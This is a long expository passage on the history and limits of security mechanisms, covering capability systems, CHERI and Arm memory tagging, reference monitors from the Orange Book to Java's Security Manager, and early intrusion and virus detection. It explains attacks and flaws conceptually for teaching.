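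Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it ran with authority from two parties and had no way to specify which authority to use for each write. It was supposed to write the statistics with its own permission and the debugging output with the user's.

The obvious repairs fail. The compiler cannot refuse to write to other directories, since users have good reasons to send output there, and someone would have to update a list of forbidden names for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose whose authority to use, but some programs soon needed more than two choices. At one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

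Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists do not solve the problem. Suppose each file has its own list, and the list for BILL leaves out the compiler. The bills are now safe. But the list for STAT has to include the compiler, so a user who gives STAT as the output file can still destroy the statistics. The two designs check different things:

```
access list    write("STAT", output)   succeeds if the compiler

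may write to STAT
capability     write(t, output)        succeeds if t is a genuine

token that permits writing
```

In the capability design, the compiler starts with a token for STAT, and the user gives it a token for the output file. A user who has no token for BILL or STAT cannot pass one on, and typing the file's name does not grant access, so the compiler needs no checks of its own.

A program that uses capabilities can still become a confused deputy if its programmer is careless. Miller and colleagues point out that this can happen when a program tries all its capabilities until one works. Capabilities let programmers keep a program's own rights separate from its caller's, but programmers still have to write the program that way.

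Ordinary Unix allows something close to this. When a program opens a file, it receives a *file descriptor*, a small number that refers to the open file. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* describes a fix in which a launcher with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, which never handles the file's name.

### From Dennis and Van Horn to Capsicum

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in 1966, in a design for computers that run several programs at once. The system keeps each program's capabilities in a protected list, and the program refers to them by their position. The program can use item 5 on its own list, but it cannot add an item by making up a number. Research systems such as Hydra and CAP developed the idea in the 1970s.

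Hardy and colleagues took it into commercial use with KeyKOS, which ran on IBM mainframes from 1983. Its programs do not distinguish between main memory and disk, so they can keep their capabilities across a restart. Hardy reports that their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. The developers had feared beforehand that capabilities would fill most of the storage. EROS, which Jonathan Shapiro and colleagues presented in 1999, brought the design to PC processors but remained a research system.

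Capsicum (2010) more modestly adds capabilities to an existing system, FreeBSD. A program first opens the files and connections it needs, then enters "capability mode". After that, it cannot open anything by a global name and must work through its descriptors, each with a list of permitted operations. The network tool `tcpdump`, for example, can open its source of packets before it starts to interpret them. If an attacker then uses a malicious packet to take over the program, they get access to little more than the packets. FreeBSD has included Capsicum since version 9, but it protects only programs adapted to use it.

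Most other operating systems did not adopt the design. *CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier capability systems often assumed new languages or entirely new software, and nearly all existing programs open files by name. Hardy also opposed compromise, writing that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog sympathetic to capabilities, attributes part of the resistance to academic tribalism and engineers' wariness of novelty. Another part came from published arguments that capabilities could not do two essential jobs.

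### Confinement and revocation

One of those jobs is *confinement*, which means keeping a program from passing on rights or information. Boebert argued in 1984 that a pure capability machine could not enforce the military rule that information may flow from low to high classification but not back. In the example, Alice has low clearance, Bob has high clearance, and there are two blocks of memory, Low and High. Alice may write to both blocks but read only Low. Bob may read both but write only to High. The attack has three steps:

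1. Alice copies her token for writing to Low into Low itself.
2. Bob, who may read Low, picks up the token.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and uses the token to write it into Low, where Alice can read it.

Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning but reject the assumption that tokens can travel wherever data can. KeyKOS and EROS had separate rights for reading data and reading tokens, so Bob could read data from Low without obtaining any token from it. Boebert's attack does work on systems such as Amoeba, where a capability is just a long secret number.

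In the systems that Miller and colleagues defend, a program can also pass a token only to a program for which it already holds a token. Starting a program without any token that leads outside is therefore enough to confine it. KeyKOS did this in practice, and Shapiro and Weber verified the EROS mechanism in 2000. This method controls the passing of tokens, but information can still leak through timing, as it can on seL4.

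The other job is *revocation*, taking back a right after granting it. Nobody can remove a token from a program that holds it. But if Alice wants to lend Bob access to a resource called Carol, she can create two small forwarding objects, F and R, and give Bob only a token for F:

```
while access lasts       Bob → F → R → Carol
after Alice revokes it   Bob → F → R   Carol
```

Bob uses F as if it were Carol. When Alice tells R to drop its token for Carol, Bob's token for F and every copy he has passed on become useless. Redell described this method in 1974. Miller and Shapiro explain in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed impossibility proofs covered only who holds which token and left out what the objects in between do with a request.

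In a mailing-list thread named after the "Myths" paper, Gutmann (2015) objected that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" any myth. Frantz (2015), in the same thread, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper answers objections by extending the capability model. Gutmann's objection is weak for confinement, which KeyKOS had achieved. Leichter's is stronger for revocation, because Alice must set up the forwarder before she shares anything, while the owner of a file with an access list can remove Bob at any time. The list also shows who can currently read the file. With capabilities, finding this out would require searching every program's tokens.

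### CHERI: pointers as capabilities

A pointer in C has the same weakness as a file name. It is only a number, and the processor lets the program use any number that falls within the program's memory. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began in 2010, replaces these numbers with capabilities that the processor checks. On Arm's Morello, a research chip with CHERI, each one looks like this:

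```
[ tag: 1 bit ][ bounds, permissions, type: 64 bits ][ address: 64 bits ]
```

The bounds define the block of memory that a program may reach through the pointer, and the permissions determine whether it may read, write or run what is there. The tag shows whether the capability is valid. Programs cannot set the tag with ordinary instructions, and the processor clears it if they write ordinary data over any part of a capability in memory.

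Take the C example with an eight-character block called `name`. Suppose the block starts at address 1000.

1. The compiler creates a capability for addresses 1000 to 1007, with permission to read and write.
2. Each time `strcpy` stores a character, the processor checks the tag, the permission and the bounds.
3. The ninth character would go to address 1008. The check fails, and the processor raises an exception, which normally stops the program.

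A program can narrow a capability's bounds but never widen them. When the processor starts, it creates a few capabilities that cover all of memory, and every later one derives from these. A memory allocator, for example, receives a capability for a large region and derives smaller ones from it. Two full-length bounds would not fit in 64 bits, so CHERI compresses them in a way that resembles floating-point numbers. The allocator must therefore round the bounds of large blocks and add padding so that no other object falls within those bounds.

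This is runtime enforcement, with a crash as the fallback action, and it is partly supported by proof. Machine-checked proofs show that Morello's instruction set enforces key properties, such as correct comparison of capability bounds, but they do not establish that the chip implements the instruction set correctly.

Freed memory is harder to protect, because a capability to a freed block still has a valid tag and correct bounds. CHERI systems put freed blocks in quarantine instead of reusing them at once. Software then sweeps through the program's memory and registers, clears the tag of every capability that points into the quarantine, and releases the blocks for reuse. Until the sweep, an old pointer may still work, but it reaches only the old block, not new data.

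The sweeps take time, and the quarantine increases memory use. *PoisonCap* (2026) offers stronger protection against use-after-free with no measurable slowdown compared with an existing sweeping method that also clears the memory. Sweeping does not cover objects on the stack, because programs create and discard them too often. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, report that the kernel of CheriBSD, the main operating system for CHERI, does not sweep its own memory either, and that it is unclear whether a practical way to do so exists.

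### How many past flaws would it have stopped?

Microsoft's security team reviewed all the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to the company in 2019. *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) concludes that CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have reliably stopped at least two thirds of them. The team made this assessment on paper, but it also attacked CheriBSD and a browser engine and developed working exploits. It found CHERI excellent against out-of-bounds accesses and weaker against use-after-free and confusion between data types. UKRI (2025), the British agency behind a programme that helped to fund Morello, puts the share of memory-safety flaws that CHERI would stop at 70% to 100%, depending on the software.

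Li and colleagues get lower figures partly because they count kernel flaws of every kind. Of 439 vulnerabilities in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels, CHERI would have blocked 61% if the kernel swept freed memory and 35% if it did not, as is currently the case for CheriBSD's kernel. For a set of device driver flaws, they estimate 70% for CHERI with sweeping and 84% for Rust, though using Rust requires rewriting the driver.

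All these studies count an attack as stopped if the program crashes instead of giving the attacker control. As with Rust's panics, an attacker may still be able to cause an outage.

### Porting effort and speed

Most C code needs only recompilation to run on CHERI. Watson and colleagues, many of whom helped create CHERI, adapted about 6 million lines of desktop software in three staff-months and changed 0.026% of them, or roughly 1,600 lines. The FreeBSD kernel needed changes to 1.4% of its lines. A typical problem is old code that stores a pointer in an ordinary integer, because the integer has no room for the pointer's bounds and the pointer's tag is lost.

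The smallest slowdown they measured was 5.7% on a standard set of benchmarks, with a retuned version of Morello and without protection for freed memory. They estimate that a mature design would have a slowdown of 1.8% to 3%. In *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*, Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues (2026) tried to port six databases to the actual Morello chip and measured the four that ran fully. Their results were more mixed.

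| Database | Lines of C/C++ | Lines added for CHERI | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 281,000 | 140 | 5% |
| LevelDB | 93,000 | 12 | 53% in memory, 48% on disk |
| SQLite | 404,000 | 35 | within measurement error |
| LadyBugDB | 370,000 | 55 | negligible |
| DuckDB | 986,000 | ran only simple queries | not measured |
| MySQL | 4.07 million | not ported | not measured |

Meignan--Masson and colleagues summarise CHERI's overhead as 20% to 60%, but LevelDB is the only complete database in their tests that falls in this range. LevelDB relies on a structure full of pointers, and CHERI doubles the size of each pointer, so fewer fit in the processor's cache. Memory use also rose by up to 66% in databases of this kind. MySQL failed because it needs the encryption library OpenSSL, and no suitable CHERI version existed.

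Morello is a first-generation prototype, so later chips may be faster. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, describe CHERI's performance as still understudied and have built a simulator that lets designers compare chips before making them.

### Chips and standards in 2026

CHERI is closest to the market in small devices. Microsoft designed CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for microcontrollers, and the British company SCI Semiconductor is building chips with it. Watson and colleagues expected SCI to start shipping in late 2024, but in November 2025 CHERIoT (2025) reported that the first of these chips, called ICENI, were still on their way back from the factory. By September 2026 SCI had more than £2 million in orders and had raised £5 million to increase production, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). For servers,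 Meignan--Masson and colleagues still class CHERI as research hardware.

RISC-V International, which maintains the open processor design RISC-V, was working on a CHERI standard in November 2025, according to CHERIoT. The widely used compiler project LLVM added its first support for the standard in May 2026, based on draft 0.9.8.2, according to LLVM's *Introduce initial support for RVY (CHERI)* (2026).

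### Memory tagging and repeated attempts

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) is already in commercial chips and requires much less change to software. It gives each 16-byte piece of memory a 4-bit tag. The allocator picks a tag for each block it allocates, often at random, and puts the same tag in unused bits of the pointer. At every access, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's tag. When the program frees the block, the allocator changes the block's tag, so an old pointer no longer matches.

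Most of the changes are in the allocator, and pointers keep their size. Meignan--Masson and colleagues ran all six databases with tagging on a commercial server, with average slowdowns from 0 to 14%.

The protection is weaker because there are only 16 tags. If a pointer strays to a block with a random tag, the tags match 1 time in 16, and the processor allows the access. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) notes that tagging always catches an overflow into the next block if the allocator gives neighbouring blocks different tags. Tagging never catches an overflow that stays within the same 16-byte piece of memory. For example, if an 8-byte heap block starts at the beginning of a piece, accesses to bytes 9 to 16 pass the check. In tests by Meignan--Masson and colleagues, tagging caught 89% of out-of-bounds accesses and 88% of uses after free, somewhat less than the theoretical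 94%. CHERI caught every out-of-bounds access.

A miss rate of 1 in 16 sounds low, but an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 16 chance, the probability that at least one of n attempts gets through is

P = 1 − (15/16)ⁿ

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 6% for one attempt, 51% for 11, 95% for 47 and 99.8% for 100. By contrast, CHERI's bounds check stops the same out-of-bounds access every time it is attempted.

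The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the response to a failed one. With immediate checking, a mismatch stops the program and leaves evidence, so a team that investigates the first crash may prevent the rest. If a server restarts automatically and nobody reads the crash reports, the attacker gets another try each time. An attacker could also try once on each of 1,000 phones and get past the check on about 62 of them, without crashing any phone more than once. An attack that needs several bad accesses in a row is less likely to succeed, since two independent ones both pass only 1 time in 256. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) therefore expects tagging to make most memory-safety exploits unreliable and easier to detect, though it cannot rule them out.

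The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to guess. *Beyond Tag Collision* (2025) cites attacks that use side channels in the processor to test tags without triggering a fault. An attacker who learns the right tag this way needs only one attempt, which raises no alarm. The same paper proposes an allocator that does not repeat a block's tag within 16 rounds of reuse and moves new blocks to random addresses, which makes guessing and probing harder.

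## Reference monitors in operating systems and in Java

CHERI checks every memory access a program makes. The reference monitor in Anderson's 1972 study was meant to check accesses of every kind, so that the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the Air Force's airlift command, which ran a mostly unclassified cargo service but occasionally had to classify a mission. Lipner served on the study's expert panel and later managed one of the projects that tried to implement its ideas.

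### The case against patching

The panel worried most about a user with legitimate access who could write programs and use them to take over the operating system. "Tiger teams" of hired attackers had tried this on many systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. The panel still thought such tests had limited value, because a team that fails to break in may just not be good enough.

Repairing the flaws that a team finds has the same weakness. After one successful attack, a manufacturer and its customer made more than 250 changes to a large operating system, which took 10 to 15 person-years. A second attack on the repaired system succeeded in less than one person-week. The panel estimated what each level of repair would cost and what an attacker would then have to spend:

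| State of the system | Cost to obtain | Cost to penetrate |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | nothing | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts of it rewritten | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesigned from the start | $10 million | "blocked" |

The last entry was a hope, since nobody had yet built such a system. The first two rows rest on more experience, and they explain why the panel called patching "futile" for this purpose. Android's falling flaw counts are consistent with this. Having fewer flaws helps against most attackers, but the Air Force had to keep secrets from foreign states that had the resources to search for months and needed to find only one flaw.

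Anderson used Honeywell's GCOS III to show what was wrong with the design of existing systems. The hardware had a *bounds register*, which confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read a file, the program called the operating system, which mostly ran with this check switched off, so the check did not cover every access. The operating system itself did not qualify as a reference monitor either. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely, and it was not tamper-proof, since several tiger teams had broken into it.

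The panel proposed to start from a mathematical model of the permitted accesses, put the enforcing code in one small component, and show at each stage of the design that it still matched the model. The component's software part became known as the *security kernel*. The panel assumed that the hardware worked, that the system knew who each user was, and that an "external authority" would decide which accesses to allow.

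### From security kernels to the Orange Book

The first large attempt was Project Guardian, which was to rebuild the time-sharing system Multics around a security kernel. It lost its funding in 1976, early in the design. The research agency ARPA then supported at least four more secure kernels, but government contractors built them, and computer manufacturers had little reason to adopt the results. The Defense Department therefore decided instead to publish criteria, let manufacturers build the products, and grade the products against the criteria.

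The criteria came out in 1983 and became known as the Orange Book. They distinguish two kinds of access control. Under *discretionary* control, users decide who may share their files. Under *mandatory* control, the system labels information, for example as secret, and prevents programs from passing it to people without the necessary clearance, even if the owner wants to share it. The last column gives the total number of evaluations that Lipner lists for 1984 to 1998. Some products appear several times because each new version needed its own evaluation.

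| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Discretionary control | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control, with a record of users' actions | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory control | 28 |
| B2 | A more carefully structured system with a formal security model | 6 |
| B3 | A full reference monitor, small enough to analyse | 5 |
| A1 | As B3, with a formally verified design | 4 |

Only B3 and A1 required a system to meet all three of Anderson's conditions, and nine of the 76 evaluations were at these two classes. A1, the highest official class, required proof only about the design. Early drafts included a class A2, which would have required proof down to the source code, but the published version reduced it to a speculative section on classes "beyond A1". The later proof of seL4 went further than A1 required.

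The Orange Book's developers expected manufacturers to start at C2 and work their way up. But by 1990, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems with a rating of B2 or higher. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems. When it considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. The government then lowered its own target, adopting a policy that agencies handling national-security information should use C2 systems by 1992.

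Evaluators and manufacturers also disagreed about what a system had to check. The criteria required access control over "named objects", and the two sides argued over whether this included the channels through which programs exchange messages. An online forum on such questions collected more than 2,500 entries. Evaluators cannot judge whether mediation is complete without an agreed list of what needs mediation. Networks made this harder because, as Schaefer points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, the classes applied explicitly to standalone computers.

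The mandatory rule itself could block legitimate work. Suppose an officer reads a secret message and wants to send an unclassified reply. A system that strictly enforces the rule has to stop the mail program from sending the reply, because the system cannot tell whether it contains secret information. The US Naval Research Laboratory examined military messaging and found that a system based on the standard model was almost unusable. Designers could exempt certain programs from the rule, but then the guarantee also depended on those programs.

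According to Lipner, by the late 1990s government-evaluated products did no better under attack than others. This is strong evidence against the evaluations but weak evidence against reference monitors, since most of the evaluated products had never been required to contain one. In 2014 the American evaluation authority concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

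### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation came closest to selling a mainstream A1 system. Its security kernel for VAX computers was a *virtual machine monitor*, a program that divides one computer into several simulated ones. Customers would keep their existing software by running Digital's ordinary operating systems, VMS and ULTRIX, inside these virtual machines. The kernel would control what the machines could share.

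In *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (1991), Karger, Zurko and colleagues describe the kernel they worked on. It ran fast enough that the team did much of its development in virtual machines on the kernel. The builders believed it could earn an A1 rating, and the tests at customers' sites went well. But it was far from tiny, with almost 50,000 executable statements, and the team never completed the formal specification of the kernel's design, which would have been more than 12,000 lines long.

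The project also took too long. Digital conceived it in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984, but full testing by outside customers began only in late 1989. By then the VAX models it ran on were slower and more expensive than newer ones, and many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, which potential customers wanted. US export rules for systems rated B3 or A1 would also have made it hard to sell the product even to NATO allies.

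Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990 because he thought the market was too small. Some of the developers thought there were enough buyers. Nobody can now check who was right, but the schedule would have been a problem either way. Each new processor or network feature meant more design work and another round of evaluation, while competitors without a security kernel could ship as soon as their products worked. Government customers often asked for high security in their tenders but later waived the requirement and bought those competitors' products.

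### Searching Linux for missing checks

Linux developers instead added a monitor to a large existing kernel. The Linux Security Modules framework places *hooks* throughout the kernel's code. Each hook calls a security module, such as SELinux, which allows or denies an operation. Complete mediation therefore depends on where the hooks are, which researchers can check in the code.

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, did this with types. They marked references to sensitive kernel data, such as open files, as "unchecked". A reference became "checked" when it passed through a hook, and functions that performed sensitive operations accepted only checked references. A type error then pointed to a possible path around the monitor. The method found several potential vulnerabilities, and the researchers showed that they could exploit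 one of them, in the code for locking files:

```
f = the file that descriptor 5 refers to
ask the security module whether the program may lock f
g = the file that descriptor 5 refers to
lock g
```

The kernel looks up the descriptor twice, and between the two lookups another thread of the program can make descriptor 5 refer to a different file. The program then locks a file that the module never approved. A person reading the code might miss this because the hook is there, but the type checker reports an error because g has not been through a hook, even though f has. The flaw in the Rust version of `install` also came from checking one thing and using another.

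The same three researchers also built a tool that records which hooks the running kernel calls and looks for operations with inconsistent checks. The tool produces fewer false alarms than the type checker, but it covers only the paths that the test programs take.

*PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the search on a much later version of Linux, using a tool that infers from the existing code which permission checks normally protect which functions. The tool then follows every path to each function and reports those where a check is missing, inconsistent or redundant. It found 36 new errors, of which kernel developers confirmed 14. The 36 may not all be security holes, since a redundant check does not harm security. The tool will also probably miss operations that have never been protected, because it learns from existing checks. Still, the result shows that the placement of the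 hooks was incomplete after more than 15 years of work on them.

### Java's Security Manager

Java seemed a better place for a reference monitor because its type system and run-time checks already stopped programs from corrupting the monitor's memory. Java 1.0 appeared in the 1990s, when web pages could include *applets*, small Java programs that ran on the visitor's computer. The Security Manager kept applets away from the user's files and most of the network. Java's library code could call it before each sensitive operation. *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, explains that this was feasible because the first version had only eight packages of library code.

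At first the rule was simple: local code could do everything, and applets very little. From Java 1.2, users could grant separate permissions to each body of code. The Security Manager then had to decide whose permissions to apply when code from several sources took part in one operation. It did this by *stack inspection*. The call stack lists the methods that are currently running, each of which called the one above it. Suppose an applet without permission to read files asks for the local time, and Java has to read its time-zone file to answer:

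```
file-reading method    Java library    may read files
time method            Java library    may read files
applet                 untrusted       may not read files
```

The Security Manager checks the call stack from the top down. The first two methods have the permission, but the applet does not, so the Security Manager refuses the request. This default protects against confused deputies such as Hardy's compiler, because both the library and its caller must have the permission an operation requires.

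But here the refusal is wrong, since reading the time-zone file on the applet's behalf is harmless. The time method therefore has to call `doPrivileged`, which makes the inspection stop at the time method, before reaching the applet. Whoever writes such a method is responsible for making sure that the caller cannot misuse it. If the time method let the applet choose which file to read, the applet could read any file on the computer.

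Stack inspection also checks only methods that are still running. If untrusted code supplies a file name and returns, and a library method opens that file later, the untrusted code is no longer on the stack. The library's programmer has to remember where the name came from.

As the library grew, programmers could get this wrong in more places. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) counts more than 1,000 methods that had to check permissions and more than 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges. Java's developers had to review every change to these methods with the Security Manager in mind.

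### Ten years of exploits

Holzinger, Triller and colleagues (2016), in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, reduced 87 public Java exploits to their essential steps and looked for common causes. The exploits relied heavily on nine weaknesses in the platform, including access to internal classes that untrusted code should never have been able to use, and confused deputies combined with *caller-sensitive* methods.

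A caller-sensitive method behaves differently depending on which code called it. Some of these methods checked only their immediate caller instead of inspecting the whole stack. If an attacker could get a trusted library method to make the call, the check passed. Checking only the immediate caller removed the protection against confused deputies that full stack inspection was meant to provide.

A collection of exploits shows where the Security Manager failed, though not how often it stopped an attack. Type safety protected the monitor from programs that tried to overwrite it, but the monitor also depended on a huge library of trusted code, and a mistake in one privileged method could be enough for a program to escape the sandbox.

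### Why Java's developers switched it off

Users can no longer enable the Security Manager in JDK 24, released in 2025. According to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*, a later release will also remove its programming interface. The developers' main reasons were that browsers no longer ran applets and that most current attacks used malicious data, which the Security Manager was poorly suited to stop. OpenJDK found that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness on a 2020 industry list. Security flaws were only a small part of the developers' argument.

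The rules were also too hard to write. To restrict an application to reading files from one directory, a developer must list every permission the application needs for its other work, because the Security Manager cannot grant everything except reading other files. Stack inspection makes the list longer, because the application must also have the permissions needed by each library it calls, unless the library uses `doPrivileged`. Few developers know their libraries well enough to write such a list. The checks were also slow, so Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line.

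Mullan and Buckley report that very few applications enabled the Security Manager and that most of these granted all permissions to their own code. A monitor configured this way runs its checks but never refuses anything. They give no usage figures, and they speak for people who wanted to stop maintaining the mechanism. But Java had printed warnings since 2021 that the Security Manager would be removed, and these drew hardly any discussion. Several projects that supported it, including the web server Tomcat, have since dropped it. Disabling it also let Java's developers delete more than 50,000 lines of code, including tests.

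### Faults of the idea and faults of execution

Security kernels, Linux's hooks and Java's Security Manager had problems mainly because they trusted too much code, their checks were scattered, or nobody could write suitable rules.

The large amount of trusted code is mostly a fault in how these systems were built. Anderson had asked for a mechanism small enough to analyse completely, and Java's library and the Linux kernel were not. seL4 shows that a kernel can be much smaller, but most services have to move out of it. The VAX kernel lies in between, since its designers took the requirement seriously and still needed tens of thousands of statements to support a commercial product.

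Scattered checks are harder to classify. A single check at the entrance to the kernel would be easy to find and review, but the program's request at that point contains only a file name or descriptor, which may refer to something else by the time the kernel uses it. Checking next to each operation prevents this but gives programmers more places to forget a check. Capability systems avoid this trade-off, so the scattering comes from adding a monitor to software designed without one, which Anderson had advised against.

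The lack of usable rules is a fault of the idea itself, at least as a plan for general-purpose software. The panel left an external authority to decide which accesses to allow. The armed forces had such an authority and a detailed system of clearances, and the resulting rule still did not suit e-mail. Most Java developers had nothing comparable. A better monitor would not have helped them work out which permissions their programs needed.

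Hardware memory protection, which descends from the bounds register on Honeywell's machine, has avoided most of these problems. Modern processors divide memory into *pages*, typically a few thousand bytes each, and keep a table for each program that lists the pages it may read or write. The processor checks the table on every memory access, and only the operating system can change it. If the program tries to use a page without permission, the processor blocks the access and hands control to the operating system, which usually ends the program.

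The rule is simple enough that the operating system can maintain it automatically, updating the table whenever it gives memory to a program or takes it back. All accesses go through one mechanism in the processor, so programmers cannot forget to call it. The check is fast because the processor caches recent lookups. Anderson had predicted that general-purpose systems would need hardware for this reason.

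In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, an attack that defeated even this monitor on many Intel processors and some others. To save time, these processors could fetch protected data and start working with it before enforcing the permission. They discarded the result, but the work left traces in the cache from which a program could reconstruct the data. Operating-system developers responded by removing most of the kernel's memory from ordinary programs' tables, which slowed some programs.

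Memory protection also enforces much simpler rules than the Security Manager did. It keeps programs apart, but it can't control which messages a program sends once that program is allowed to send e-mail. Mullan and Buckley now advise people to confine whole Java applications with containers, virtual machines or the operating system's own sandboxes. A boundary around the whole application is easier to enforce, but it doesn't allow separate rules for each library inside. These boundaries differ in strength. Containers on the same machine share one Linux kernel and depend on its scattered checks, while each virtual machine has its own kernel and relies on the hardware and a usually much smaller monitor for isolation.

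## Antivirus and intrusion detection: what detection has achieved

If a thief logs in with an employee's password, a reference monitor allows the thief to do anything the employee could. James P. Anderson, the consultant whose earlier study had described the reference monitor, addressed this problem in *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980). The report proposed searching for such thieves in *audit trails*, the activity logs that mainframes kept mainly for billing.

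### Abnormal use and known attacks

Anderson sorted insider threats by how hard they are to find. A *masquerader* uses someone else's account, and because this adds to the owner's normal use, it should show up as odd hours, extra sessions or unfamiliar files. A legitimate user who abuses their own access is harder to find, and Anderson thought no statistical method would catch someone who copied two records too many. The *clandestine user* is the hardest to find, because they have taken control of the operating system and can stop it from recording anything. Anderson suggested that each major component keep its own log, so that an intruder would have to disable every log to stay hidden.

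Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) made the idea of "abnormal" use more exact. The system keeps a profile of each user, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of measures such as failed logins per day. It flags a new value x if

|x − μ| > d · σ

for some chosen d. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/d² of values fall outside this range, whatever the shape of the distribution. For d = 4 the limit is 6.25%, so a system with 1,000 users could raise 62 false alarms a day on a single measure without violating the guarantee. If the values followed a bell curve, the figure would be one false alarm every 16 days or so, but people's computer use rarely follows a bell curve.

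Denning's method is a form of *anomaly detection*, which flags departures from normal behaviour. *Signature detection* looks for patterns from known attacks, such as a sequence of bytes that occurs in a particular virus. Someone responding to a signature match knows which attack they are probably dealing with, but a new attack has no signature yet. An anomaly detector may catch a new attack, but its alarm shows only that something unusual happened.

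### Why no virus detector can be perfect

A computer virus is a program that changes other programs to include a copy of itself. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no detector can read every program and always decide correctly whether it is a virus. Suppose there were such a detector, D. An attacker could then write a program that calls D on itself:

```
program CV
  if D(CV) = "not a virus"
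  then infect another program
  else do nothing harmful
```

If a detector D classifies the program CV as harmless, CV infects another program and is therefore a virus. If D classifies CV as a virus, CV never infects anything. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

For a given detector D, the proof constructs one program that D misclassifies, but D might still be right about every other program. A detector can also avoid one kind of error, missed viruses or false alarms, by accepting more of the other. For example, it could flag every program that might modify another program, which would catch all viruses but also flag installers and compilers. Cohen notes that a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition.

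Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the result does not rule out changing a suspicious program before running it. The system can redirect everything the program writes to a temporary copy of the file system and delete the copy afterwards. The program then cannot infect any permanent file, and nobody has to decide whether it is a virus. This is runtime enforcement, and it has the usual drawback of a strict rule, since it also stops harmless programs from saving their work.

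Antivirus companies have had more trouble with a simpler observation of Cohen's, that an attacker who has studied a detector can write a virus it misses, even though any given virus can be detected once someone has studied it. In his example, a scanner refuses to run any file whose first line is 1234567, so the attacker changes the line to 123456 and the scanner no longer finds the virus. Cohen also describes a virus that inserts random harmless statements into each new copy, so that copies need not look alike.

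### The base-rate problem

Even without an attacker who adapts, a detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small organisation whose computers log a million records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 records are intrusive. Write I for an intrusive record and A for an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the *precision*, the share of alarms that are real:

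P(I | A) = P(I) P(A | I) / [P(I) P(A | I) + P(not I) P(A | not I)]

Suppose the detector flags 99% of intrusive records and 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises

- 20 × 0.99 = 19.8 true alarms
- 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

and the precision is 19.8 / 1,019.8, or about 2%. Improving detection to 100% would add only a fifth of a true alarm per day. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

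| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

For half the alarms to be real, the detector can wrongly flag only about 2 in every 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson doubted that detectors could achieve this rate while still catching most intrusions, and expected that the person reading the alarms would learn to ignore them. Combining every ten related records into one event would reduce the workload but not improve precision, since there would still be about 100 false alarms for 2 true ones.

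If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, only one of the 1,000 false alarms would remain and precision would rise to 95%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a harmless event that triggers one detector, such as an administrator copying a whole database at night, often triggers another for the same reason.

### Why learned detectors were slow to spread

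By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors trained on network traffic, but few organisations used them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave several reasons in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Normal traffic varies enormously, and errors do more harm than a wrong book recommendation from a shop. When an alarm reports only a deviation, an analyst has to work out what it means. Sommer and Paxson also thought that researchers lacked realistic public data for testing their detectors.

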